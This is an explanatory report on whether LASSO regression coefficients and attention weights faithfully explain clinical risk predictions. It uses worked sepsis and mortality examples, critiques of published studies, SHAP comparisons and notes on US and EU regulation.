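# LASSO coefficients and attention weights as explanations of clinical prediction models

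## What would count as an explanation of a clinical prediction?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an outcome, such as death within seven days or the onset of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), from data the hospital has already recorded. These models range from formulas short enough to work out on paper to neural networks with too many numbers for anyone to follow the calculation by eye. A wrong score can lead to a missed diagnosis or needless antibiotics, so clinicians and hospital managers often want to know why a model scored a patient as it did. Developers tend to answer with numbers the model already contains, which are the coefficients for a regression (LASSO is a popular method of fitting them) and often the attention weights for a neural network. Whether these numbers amount to an explanation depends on what the explanation is meant to do,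 and people want explanations to do quite different things.

### From the record to the ward

The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of a patient's diagnoses, measurements, drugs and notes. Vital signs may be recorded every few minutes in intensive care and every few hours elsewhere, laboratory results appear only when someone orders the test, and diagnosis codes are sometimes added only after discharge, when the hospital prepares its bill. The EHR therefore reflects what staff did as well as the patient's condition, and a model can learn patterns in either.

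To produce a score, software pulls the latest values from the record, fills gaps by some rule (such as carrying the last measurement forward) and runs the model, perhaps once an hour. The score appears in a column of the ward's patient list or, if it crosses a threshold, as an alert on a nurse's or doctor's screen. Some products also list a few of the variables that pushed the score up. The model may come with the record software, which is widely used in the US. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, products certified under a US government programme support care at more than 96% of hospitals there.

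Research on explanations is mostly done on stored records rather than on the ward. Much of it uses the third or fourth version of MIMIC, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For example, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks on diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV. The networks predicted death (in data on 137,778 patients), length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Sharing a database makes studies easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence reflects the practices of one hospital.

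### A score worked out by hand

Logistic regression is the simplest model in common use, and it works in log-odds. If a patient's risk is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a risk of 10% to about −2.2. The model multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds the products to a constant. The total, z, is the patient's predicted log-odds, which the model converts into a risk with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

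A hypothetical sepsis model uses three variables: heart rate, lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen) and whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture (a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood). The table shows worked examples for two patients.

| | Coefficient | Patient A | Adds to A's score | Patient B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −4.0 | | −4.0 |
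| Heart rate, per 10 beats above 80 | 0.3 | 110 | +0.9 | 100 | +0.6 |
| Lactate, per mmol/L above 1 | 0.5 | 3 | +1.0 | 5 | +2.0 |
| Blood culture ordered | 1.5 | yes | +1.5 | no | 0 |
| Total (log-odds) | | | −0.6 | | −1.4 |
| Risk | | | 35% | | 20% |

A coefficient changes the log-odds by the same amount for every patient, but the resulting change in risk depends on the patient's other features. Ordering a culture always adds 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. This raises the risk from 11% to 35% for Patient A, and from 1.8% to 7.6% for a patient with a heart rate of 80 and a lactate of 1.

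Researchers usually report how well a clinical prediction model performs with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went on to have the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three networks that Fan and colleagues trained reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for death and 0.84 to 0.86 for ketoacidosis. The AUC measures only ranking, so it does not show how many of the patients a model flags have the outcome. On average across alert thresholds, roughly one in ten of the patients those networks would flag for ketoacidosis truly had it. A high AUC is also not evidence for any explanation, because two models can rank patients equally well while depending on different variables.

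Logistic regression has no built-in way to represent time, so someone has to summarise a patient's history into single values before the model can use it. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads the history as a sequence, one time step (an hour, a day or a visit) after another. At each step it updates a list of numbers called its memory. Learned multipliers between 0 and 1 set how much of the old memory is kept and how much new information is added. A final layer turns the memory into a risk. The LSTM has no single number for heart rate like the 0.3 in the table.

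### Why coefficients and attention weights

LASSO is regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which shrinks them and sets some to exactly zero. A model that began with several hundred candidate variables may end with fifteen, few enough for a doctor to read. These are easy to sort by coefficient size, and the result looks like a ranking of what matters.

Neural networks that use attention also produce weights that can be displayed. An attention weight is a learned number that the network recomputes for each input and multiplies by part of that input or of its internal state. The weights are usually non-negative and sum to one over a set, such as the hours of a hospital stay. Attention became popular in machine translation in the mid-2010s, where plots showed which source words had the most weight as the network produced each translated word. A plot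 of the weights over a patient's hours or visits has the same appeal. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) attribute the wide use of attention for clinical time series largely to the perception that it makes models interpretable.

LASSO coefficients and attention weights come with the trained model, so obtaining them takes little extra computation. The usual alternative is to apply an attribution method to the model, a procedure that scores each input's importance to a prediction. SHAP and LIME, two of the best known, feed the model altered versions of a patient's data and calculate each input's importance from the changes in the output, without using the model's internals. In its exact form, SHAP compares the prediction with and without a variable for every possible combination of the other variables. With 20 variables, that is more than half a million comparisons per variable,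 so in practice software uses a sample of them.

Fan and colleagues estimated that SHAP would need 300 hours, and LIME 64, to explain all 137,778 of their mortality predictions, and they call both methods computationally infeasible. That is fair for an audit of a whole hospital population, but the SHAP figure comes to about eight seconds per patient, which a doctor with one alert to consider could tolerate. Saving time is therefore a strong reason to use the numbers already inside the model for audits, but a rather weak one at the bedside, and it doesn't make those numbers right in either setting.

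An audit and a bedside alert also call for different explanations. The coefficients in the table are the same for every patient, so a hospital committee could study them before the model went live. Explaining one patient's score requires the contribution of each input, which is the amount it adds to or subtracts from that score. A blood culture has the largest coefficient in the table, but nobody ordered one for Patient B, so it contributes nothing to that patient's score, most of which comes from lactate. A screen that ranked inputs by coefficient would still show Patient B's doctor the blood culture first.

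An attention network, by contrast, computes a new set of weights for each patient, so a general statement such as "the model relies on the last six hours" requires averaging over many patients, and the average may describe few of them.

### Four tests of an explanation

Suppose the invented model triggers an alert whenever the risk passes 15%, and does so for Patient A. One version of the software prints what I will call the arithmetic list, which gives the contributions from the table from largest to smallest, starting with the culture order. Another version prints the textbook list, which gives only the raised lactate and the fast heart rate. Its designer left out the culture order because they thought doctors would find it an odd reason for suspecting sepsis.

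*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on. The arithmetic list is faithful by construction because it is the calculation itself, but the textbook list is not faithful. Deleting only the culture order from the data lowers Patient A's risk to 11%, below the alert threshold. Returning only the heart rate to its reference value leaves the risk at 18%, and doing the same for lactate leaves it at 17%, both still high enough to trigger the alert. Researchers test faithfulness in much the same way, by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and measuring how far the prediction moves. Fan and colleagues treat faithfulness as a minimum requirement. They accept that an explanation may not give any immediately useful insight, but consider it "fundamentally untrustworthy" if it has no bearing on the model's output.

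*Plausibility* is how well an explanation matches what a clinician would expect. The textbook list is plausible because doctors learn to look for a raised lactate and a fast heart rate. Clinicians can rate plausibility without access to the model, which makes it easy to study. This also limits what the ratings can show, because a doctor reading the textbook list could not tell that its designer had left out the largest contribution.

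An explanation can seem plausible to doctors and still be wrong about the disease. Doctors can be mistaken, and a model may depend on a real pattern that they had not noticed. It may also depend on a proxy variable, an input that predicts the outcome because it records something else. For example, a culture order doesn't cause sepsis, but it predicts sepsis because it records a doctor's suspicion.

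*Stability* is how far an explanation stays the same when someone refits the model on similar data or from another random start. Doctors who suspect sepsis often order cultures and antibiotics together. If the hospital refitted the model on next year's records, the new model might put the weight on the antibiotic order instead of the culture order and predict just as well. Each model's list of contributions would be faithful to that model, but the main reason listed for a patient in the same condition would be different.

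Retraining a neural network from different random starting values can change its attention scores. Yadav and Subbian trained 1,000 variants of one LSTM with attention, differing only in these values, and found significant inconsistencies in the scores for individual patients. They also take this as a challenge to the scores' faithfulness, but the inconsistency doesn't establish that. The models may reach their predictions in different ways, and each model's scores could still accurately reflect how it does so. Testing this requires intervening on each model separately.

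The last test is *usefulness to a decision*, meaning whether clinicians who see the explanation decide better than those who see only the score. The arithmetic list is faithful but probably fails this test, because the doctor who ordered the culture learns mainly that ordering it raised the score. Usefulness also depends on time. An explanation that would help a committee over an afternoon may not help a nurse who has two minutes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document on which software the agency regulates as a medical device, reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion.

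### What regulators ask for

In the United States, explanation matters most in determining whether software is regulated as a medical device. By statute, decision-support software is exempt only if it meets four criteria, one of which is that its maker intends clinicians to be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's nonbinding guidance describes a hypothetical tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and counts as a device partly because it gives clinicians no information about the key variables behind its recommendations. A sepsis alarm is a device however well its maker explains it, because it supports a time-critical decision. The guidance doesn't prescribe a method for finding the key variables or a test of whether a list of them is faithful to the model.

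Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of certified record software to show users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool, including its training data, validation and known limits. The California Attorney General (2026) likened this model card to a nutrition label. The card describes the tool in general but does not explain an individual patient's score. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the responsible federal office has removed the requirement, partly on the ground that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. Some commenters on the proposal had replied that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. The Government Accountability Office's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the removal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

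The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. This requirement does not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law. National Law Review includes medical devices in this group. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where the law on a product already gives equivalent protection.

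## What does the size of a LASSO coefficient tell you?

A LASSO coefficient gives the change in predicted log-odds when one variable rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. This describes the model exactly, but it is narrower than a measure of the variable's importance. Its size also depends on the unit of measurement and on how much the fitting procedure shrank it towards zero, so ranking variables by coefficient size can easily put the wrong one first.

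### How the penalty changes the numbers

Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. LASSO does the same but charges for size. Take n patients, where yᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 if not, and pᵢ is that patient's predicted risk. LASSO chooses the constant and the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

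LASSO chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of two parts. The first part is small when the predicted risks fit the outcomes. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, excluding the constant, multiplied by a number λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model to most of the data with many values of λ and see which value gives the best predictions for the rest.

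LASSO applies the same λ to every coefficient, so the variables need a common scale. Software usually standardises them first, subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation (SD). After fitting, it can divide each coefficient by its variable's SD to restore the original units. Published coefficients may be in standardised or original units, and papers don't always make clear which.

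Logistic LASSO has no simple formula for its solution, but LASSO for continuous outcomes does if the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated. Larsson and Wallin (2025) use this formula in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* to show how LASSO changes each coefficient. LASSO moves the unpenalised estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero, which is called soft-thresholding. With a threshold of 0.3, estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Logistic LASSO behaves in much the same way.

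In this example, shrinkage preserves the order of the coefficients but changes their proportions. The first estimate was 1.8 times the second, and after shrinkage it is three times as large. The bias is deliberate, because less extreme coefficients tend to predict better in new patients. But the right amount of shrinkage is hard to estimate from a small dataset. In *Penalisation and shrinkage methods can produce unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues estimated the best factor by which to multiply all the coefficients of a blood pressure model. The 95% interval was 0.77 to 1.18 with 262 patients and 0.43 to 1.21 with 50 patients. They found similar uncertainty in the choice of λ.

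*Interpretable machine learning for early detection of carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae in ICUs* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports coefficients with and without the LASSO penalty. Its models predict which intensive care patients have an infection that resists carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors hold in reserve. LASSO gave a history of multidrug-resistant infection a coefficient of 1.083, and an ordinary regression on nearly the same variables gave it 2.455. The coefficient for earlier carbapenem treatment rose from 0.451 to 1.544, but the one for APACHE II, a severity score, rose only from 0.099 to 0.118. The history of resistant infection moved from third place to first, and the paper calls it the highest-weight predictor. Removing the penalty removed a bias, but the new estimate is very imprecise because only eight patients in the training data had such a history. The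 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 1.2 to 115.

Even on one dataset, which variable has the largest coefficient in absolute value can depend on the penalty strength, λ. Many analysts use the λ with the best cross-validated fit, while others prefer the largest λ that fits almost as well, because it leaves fewer variables. *Machine learning—based analysis of blood biomarker features in spastic cerebral palsy* reports both. The stricter penalty keeps 19 variables, with mean platelet volume first (−1.889) and direct bilirubin second (−1.886). The looser one keeps 23, with direct bilirubin first (−2.500) and mean platelet volume third (−2.227). The same five variables lead under both penalties, but their order changes, so the paper's description of the ranking as stable is fair only for which variables are in the top five.

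### Units and spread

Suppose a model of hospital death has a coefficient of 0.8 per mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and 0.04 per year for age. Creatinine's coefficient is twenty times as large as age's. But many laboratories outside the US report creatinine in µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L. In those units, the same model has a creatinine coefficient of about 0.009, which is smaller than age's, although it predicts the same risk for every patient.

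A standardised coefficient is the change in log-odds for a rise of one SD in a predictor, so it doesn't depend on units. If creatinine has an SD of 0.5 mg/dL and age an SD of 15 years, the standardised coefficients are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.04 × 15 = 0.60, so age has the larger one. But standardised coefficients depend on who was in the data. Among elderly patients with an age SD of 8 years, age's coefficient would be only 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 and creatinine's would again be larger, even though the model is the same.

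The reversal is easy to find in published work. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LASSO on 11,468 MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis and acute kidney injury. It lists coefficients for ten variables and separate SDs for survivors and non-survivors. Multiplying each coefficient by the variable's combined SD gives an approximate standardised coefficient. The table shows seven of these.

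| Variable | Published coefficient | Approximate SD | Coefficient × SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | −0.1486 | 1.3 (if in mg/dL) | −0.20 |
| Red cell distribution width | 0.1006 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Lactate | 0.0554 | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.0323 | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| Age | 0.0246 | 8.1 | 0.20 |
| Weight | −0.0134 | 23 | −0.31 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | −0.0042 | 76 | −0.32 |

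Oxygen pressure has the smallest published coefficient of the ten variables, but it ties with weight for the largest effect when each coefficient is multiplied by its variable's standard deviation (SD). A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fitted to the same patients ranked it second. The unit for creatinine is a guess. The paper evidently reports patients' creatinine in µmol/L, but a coefficient of −0.1486 per µmol/L would mean that a one-SD rise lowers the log-odds by more than 17, which is absurd. A reader therefore could not safely recompute a patient's score from this table.

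### From coefficient to contribution

Suppose the invented model is applied to a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL in a hospital where the averages are 65 years and 1.0 mg/dL. Relative to the average patient, creatinine contributes 0.8 × (3.0 − 1.0) = +1.6 to the log-odds and age contributes 0.04 × (60 − 65) = −0.2. Age has the larger standardised coefficient, but creatinine moves this patient's score eight times as far from the average. These contributions depend on the reference point. If they were measured from zero instead of from the average, each variable would contribute +2.4.

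Whichever reference the software uses, the contributions and the matching constant add up exactly to the score. People call logistic regression a "white-box" model in this sense, as *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* (Kelly, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) does. The full set of coefficients, given with the constant and the units, is therefore faithful by construction, as the arithmetic list for the sepsis model was. A ranking summarizes this faithful explanation but leaves out the patient's values, and usually the units and the constant too, so it can mislead even when every number in it is right.

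Even with standardised coefficients, you have to choose whether to summarise a predictor's effect across all patients or in an individual patient. In the data of Pan and colleagues, a history of resistant infection has an SD of about 0.17 because so few patients have one. Its standardised LASSO coefficient is therefore 0.18, below the 0.22 for age. The history hardly matters for the average patient, but for someone who has it, it adds 1.08 to the log-odds, as much as 35 extra years of age.

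### Rare variables and zeros

Rarity also affects whether a variable gets into the model. A yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for a share q of patients has an SD of √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is a half and about 0.1 when q is 1%. Suppose one variable of each kind has a true coefficient of 1, and the LASSO threshold is just above 0.1 on the standardised scale. The common variable's standardised coefficient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, which is about 0.8 in the original units. The rare variable's shrinks from about 0.1 to 0, so the model leaves it out even though its true coefficient is the same.

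Larsson and Wallin show that dividing yes-or-no variables by their variance instead of their SD corrects this in the simple uncorrelated case, though it makes the estimates noisier. They also compared standardising with dividing each variable by its largest absolute value. In a dataset on triazine compounds, the five variables with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero under the other method. Hospital records contain thousands of rare diagnosis and drug codes, so the choice of scaling may strongly affect which variables appear important in a clinical LASSO model.

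Clinical papers often treat a zero coefficient as a sign that the variable is unimportant. *Predicting extrauterine growth restriction at the parenteral-enteral nutrition transition* describes LASSO as shrinking "irrelevant predictors to zero", and *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Predicting and Assessing the Risk*, a study of diabetic kidney disease, describes it as removing "redundant or irrelevant features". "Redundant" is more accurate than "irrelevant". A variable can get a zero because its effect was real but below the threshold, because it was rare, or because LASSO kept a correlated variable in its place. It can also get a zero because its effect is not a straight line. For example, low and high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a single coefficient for temperature may be near zero.

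A zero coefficient shows only that this model ignores the variable. A non-zero coefficient doesn't prove that the variable is relevant either, since LASSO tends to select some irrelevant variables along with the relevant ones (Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues, 2024, *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data*).

### Interactions and summarised histories

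A plain LASSO model adds the same amount for a raised creatinine at age 40 as at age 80. To let one variable's effect depend on another, analysts can add the product of the two as an extra variable. If the invented model also had a coefficient of 0.01 on creatinine × age, one more mg/dL would add 0.8 + 0.01 × age, which is 1.4 at age 60. The 0.8 alone would be the effect at age 0. If the product were rewritten as creatinine × (age − 65), the coefficient on creatinine would become 1.45 and every prediction would stay the same. If the analyst makes that change before fitting, the model may change, because the penalty applies to different coefficients. Larsson and Wallin found that one common way of scaling such products biases the estimates.

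Summarising measurements over time causes a similar problem. Researchers often reduce a patient's readings over a day or a stay to their mean, minimum, maximum and SD. Heart rate then has four coefficients, none of which is "the effect of heart rate". Suppose a patient's four readings are 80, 90, 100 and 130 beats per minute, and the coefficients are 0.01 for the mean, 0.02 for the maximum, −0.03 for the SD and 0 for the minimum. If the last reading had been 140, the change in the maximum alone would add 0.20 to the log-odds. But the mean would also rise by 2.5 and the SD by about 4, so the log-odds would rise by only 0.10. The coefficient for the maximum describes what happens when the maximum changes and the other summaries stay fixed, which could not have happened to this patient.

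Adding the four contributions gives an accurate total for heart rate. The total does not reflect timing, because a heart rate that climbs from 80 to 130 has the same four summaries as one that falls from 130 to 80.

### When the list is too long to read

No study here gives a number of coefficients above which a linear model becomes unreadable, and the limit probably depends on who is reading. Most variables in a large record-based model are codes that any one patient lacks. If contributions are measured relative to the code being absent, a model with 500 non-zero coefficients might produce only 20 or 30 non-zero contributions for a given patient. A doctor can therefore have a manageable list for one patient even when the full list of coefficients is too long for a committee to review.

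Showing only the largest contributions can mislead when the many small ones left out add up to a large amount. Suppose the ten largest contributions sum to +1.5 and the other 290 average −0.004 each. Those 290 sum to about −1.2, which cancels most of the displayed total. A useful check is how much of the score the displayed variables account for in typical patients. If they account for little of it, the top ten is a poor explanation, even if the complete list is faithful.

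Some methods produce shorter models than LASSO with a modest loss of accuracy. Fridgeirsson and colleagues built 840 models of 21 outcomes in patients with depression, with up to 72,254 candidate variables. LASSO and a related method, the elastic net, ranked patients best. Two methods that penalise the number of coefficients, regardless of their size, came last, but their models averaged only 13 and 17 coefficients. The average difference in AUC between the best and worst methods was 0.028. A shorter model may well be worth that loss if a committee has to check it line by line.

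Grouping contributions also shortens the list, since contributions in a linear model can be added in any combination without changing the total. Kelly and colleagues built grouping into their 91-input model, which combines answers to individual questions into questionnaire scores before predicting which mental health treatment suits a patient. A clinician can look at the scores first and the questions afterwards.

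Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, introduced uniLasso, a newer fitting method that makes each coefficient keep the sign it has when its variable alone predicts the outcome. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) reports that for coronary heart disease, uniLasso's model was over 50% sparser than LASSO's, with a difference in test error of only 0.001. The paper treats sign changes as a weakness in LASSO's interpretability. Matching signs do make a list of coefficients easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate, because a changed sign is sometimes the correct result of considering variables jointly.

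### How recent papers report rankings

Papers from 2026 commonly sort variables by absolute coefficient, often when the variables are on different scales. Pan and colleagues print a column headed "Abs_Coef" that includes yes-or-no variables, age in years and haemoglobin in its laboratory unit. *Development and internal validation of a nomogram for predicting adverse pregnancy outcomes* says the larger coefficients of two complications, HELLP syndrome (0.597) and restricted fetal growth (0.388), indicate "stronger associations". Gestational age at admission has a coefficient of −0.191. If that is per week, a four-week difference affects the prediction more than either complication does.

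Standardising only some of the variables doesn't put all the coefficients on the same scale. In *Building an early warning model for the risk of suicide attempt*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,229 inpatients with depression and converted only the continuous variables to SD units. Female sex and education ranked highest of the 16 predictors by absolute coefficient, and age ranked last. About 68% of the patients were women, so the coefficient for sex covers a difference of just over two SDs, while the coefficient for age covers one. This roughly doubles the coefficient for sex relative to age. The difference in scale is unlikely to fully explain the ranking, because a random forest on the same 16 variables ranked age first by SHAP value, and a forest can capture curved relationships that a linear model misses.

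*An interpretable machine learning model for predicting central lymph node metastasis* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) defines importance as the absolute standardised coefficient when screening variables for a thyroid cancer model. Its final regression table uses raw units, and an inflammation index has a coefficient of 0.001 with a p-value of 0.005. The index runs into the hundreds, so a small coefficient per unit does not mean its effect is small. The table also prints per-unit odds ratios beside group labels. The odds ratio for age, 0.971 per year, appears next to "≤55", which wrongly suggests that younger patients had slightly lower odds of spread to the lymph nodes. In the paper's own counts, 50% of tumours in the younger group had spread, against 38% in the older group.

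*Interpretable machine learning for prognostic prediction in critically ill patients* lists 44 variables "in descending order of feature importance". The list starts with age, insurance type and race, continues with vital signs and blood tests, and ends with diagnoses and treatments, so it looks much more like the column order of a spreadsheet than a ranking from a regression.

A more basic problem is that in several of these papers LASSO only chose the variables, and a different model makes the predictions. Pan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and the kidney injury study by Zhang and colleagues all use boosted trees. The LASSO coefficients are faithful to the LASSO model, which nobody will use at the bedside. In the kidney study, logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC than the boosted trees on the internal test data (0.745 against 0.728), but the trees did much better on 257 patients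 from another hospital (0.916 against 0.767). Zhang and colleagues urge caution about the result from that small sample.

### What SHAP adds to a linear model

Some papers do keep LASSO as the final model and then explain it with SHAP. In a linear model, a variable adds the same amount whichever others are present, so SHAP's many comparisons all give the same answer. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, gives the result for independent inputs, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it:

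SHAP value = coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

For the invented patient, this is +1.6 for creatinine and −0.2 for age, the same contributions we worked out by hand. The usual SHAP bar chart averages the absolute values over all patients, so for a linear model each bar is the absolute coefficient times the variable's average distance from its mean. For bell-shaped variables that distance is about 0.8 SDs, so the chart ranks them in the same order as their standardised coefficients. For a yes-or-no variable the distance is 2q(1 − q), which shrinks the bars for rare variables even more than standardising does. With the LASSO coefficients of Pan and colleagues, the history of resistant infection would have a bar of about 0.06, a third of the length of the bar for age.

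Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LASSO regression-based machine learning model for differentiating spinal tuberculosis*, used SHAP on a 12-variable LASSO model and cite its value for explaining "black box" models, though a 12-variable regression isn't a black box. A better reason to use SHAP here is that the model chooses between three diagnoses. Each diagnosis has its own set of coefficients, and the three probabilities must sum to one, so no single coefficient shows how a blood test result changes the probability of tuberculosis. The SHAP values do show this, because they are in units of probability. For one patient, they account for a rise in the probability of a non-infectious spinal condition from 31% to 59%. This reason is weaker when a model has only two possible outcomes. *Identification and validation of STEAP3 as a ferroptosis-related biomarker in heart failure* ranks the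 genes in a LASSO model by SHAP value, but on the log-odds scale, coefficients and averages would give the same ranking.

Converting log-odds to probabilities expresses contributions in percentage points, which are easier for a doctor to understand. But the same feature value no longer always contributes the same amount, because its effect on risk depends on the patient's other features, as it did for the blood culture order. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate SHAP formulas for log-odds, probabilities and yes-or-no decisions.

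Another version of SHAP accounts for correlations between inputs by estimating a left-out variable's value from the other variables instead of drawing it independently. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which this version gives a variable with a coefficient of zero as much credit as a correlated variable that the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the choice between the two versions as the one in its title. A hospital that wants to know whether its model uses patients' insurance type needs the version that is true to the model, which draws values independently, or it can look up the coefficient.

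## What does an attention weight over time steps tell you?

Summaries such as a mean or a maximum lose the order of a patient's readings. An attention network processes the hours in order, so it can distinguish a rising heart rate from a falling one. It also computes a weight for each hour, which software can show as a heat map. In the standard design, the network averages its internal states over all the hours, and each weight is one hour's share of that average. The weight doesn't measure how much that hour's measurements contributed to the prediction, or show whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk. Researchers have built networks whose weights apply more directly to the data, but even in these, a large weight can accompany a small effect on the prediction.

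### From hidden states to a weighted average

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention so that a translation network would not have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. A long hospital stay poses the same problem. At each time step t, an LSTM combines the new data xₜ with what it carried forward from the step before, and computes a list of numbers called the hidden state:

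hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Without attention, the network would typically predict from the last hidden state alone. With attention, a small extra network first gives every hidden state a score. A common form, which *FIRST-ICU* uses in a model that forecasts treatments in intensive care, is

eₜ = w · tanh(W hₜ)

Training sets the numbers in W and w, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

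αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ)

The network then multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. A last layer converts this weighted average, c = Σₜ αₜhₜ, into log-odds and then into a risk.

Suppose a patient has been in hospital for three hours and the hourly scores are 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Adding 5 to every score would not change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights also depend on the number of steps. With equal scores, each hour of a three-hour stay gets 0.33 and each hour of a 48-hour stay gets 0.02, so a weight of 0.10 is low for the shorter stay and high for the longer one.

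### Why a weight on an hour is not a weight on its data

To see what the 0.67 on hour 3 covers, take a much simpler network whose hidden state is a single number. At each hour it keeps 80% of the old state and adds the new measurement, so hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + xₜ. The patient's lactate is 2 units above normal in hour 1 and normal afterwards, which makes the three inputs 2, 0 and 0. The hidden states are then 2, 1.6 and 1.28, and their weighted average is

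0.09 × 2 + 0.24 × 1.6 + 0.67 × 1.28 = 1.42

All of this comes from the lactate in hour 1, which has a weight of 0.09. A heat map would show hour 3 as darkest, although nothing abnormal happened then.

With the attention weights held fixed, one extra unit of lactate would add 0.71 to the average if it came in hour 1, 0.78 in hour 2 and 0.67 in hour 3. The three hours' data therefore matter about equally, even though the attention weights differ sevenfold. This sum is easy in the toy network because the amount carried forward is fixed at 0.8. In a real LSTM, that amount changes with the patient's data, so no fixed number can be used to correct the weights.

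Bahdanau and colleagues described this mixing in their translation network, which read each sentence in both directions. They wrote that the state for each word holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the nearby words, and that the weight reflects the importance of that state. But when they plotted the weights, they read them as showing which positions in the sentence mattered. This shortcut worked fairly well in translation, and the plots correctly matched "European Economic Area" to its French equivalent, which has the words in reverse order. A translation network has to keep track of individual words, but a network that only outputs one risk per patient doesn't have to keep track of individual time steps.

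In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) think this missing incentive probably explains why attention weights fail as explanations of such networks. They estimated how much information hidden states share with the words at the same positions. The estimate for common words was 3.7 in a task about types of anaemia that used MIMIC discharge summaries. It rose to 5.3 when they added each word's input back into its hidden state, so the ordinary network had evidently discarded or overwritten some of the information in each word.

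They also asked what the network would predict if all the weight were on one hidden state. Because the last layer is linear, the final log-odds are a weighted average of the log-odds that each state would give alone. If nearly every state alone gives the final answer, it hardly matters how the weight is divided among them. On a news-sorting task, single states gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. On the anaemia summaries the average was only 0.57, close to the 0.5 of an undecided model, so this problem was much milder in the medical text.

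In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the hidden states are by taking the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. This average is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. It was 0.46 for the anaemia task and 0.61 for a diabetes task, also from MIMIC summaries, against 0.02 for random directions. When the states are this similar, very different sets of weights produce similar averages. The researchers suggest that each state may summarise the whole text instead of representing its own word. Both studies used words as time steps, so the same figures may not hold for hourly vital signs, but an LSTM carries information forward in the same way for both.

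How much information mixes across time steps depends on the part of the network before the attention layer. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compares three kinds. An LSTM can bring in information from distant steps, and a convolutional network only from a fixed number of neighbours. A plain network that processes each step separately brings in nothing from other steps, so its attention weight on hour t applies to hour t's data. However, this network can't learn from the order of events. In tests by Mohankumar and colleagues, a plain network was nearly as accurate as the LSTM for anaemia (88.3% against 88.5%) but clearly worse for diabetes (85.4% against 92.3%).

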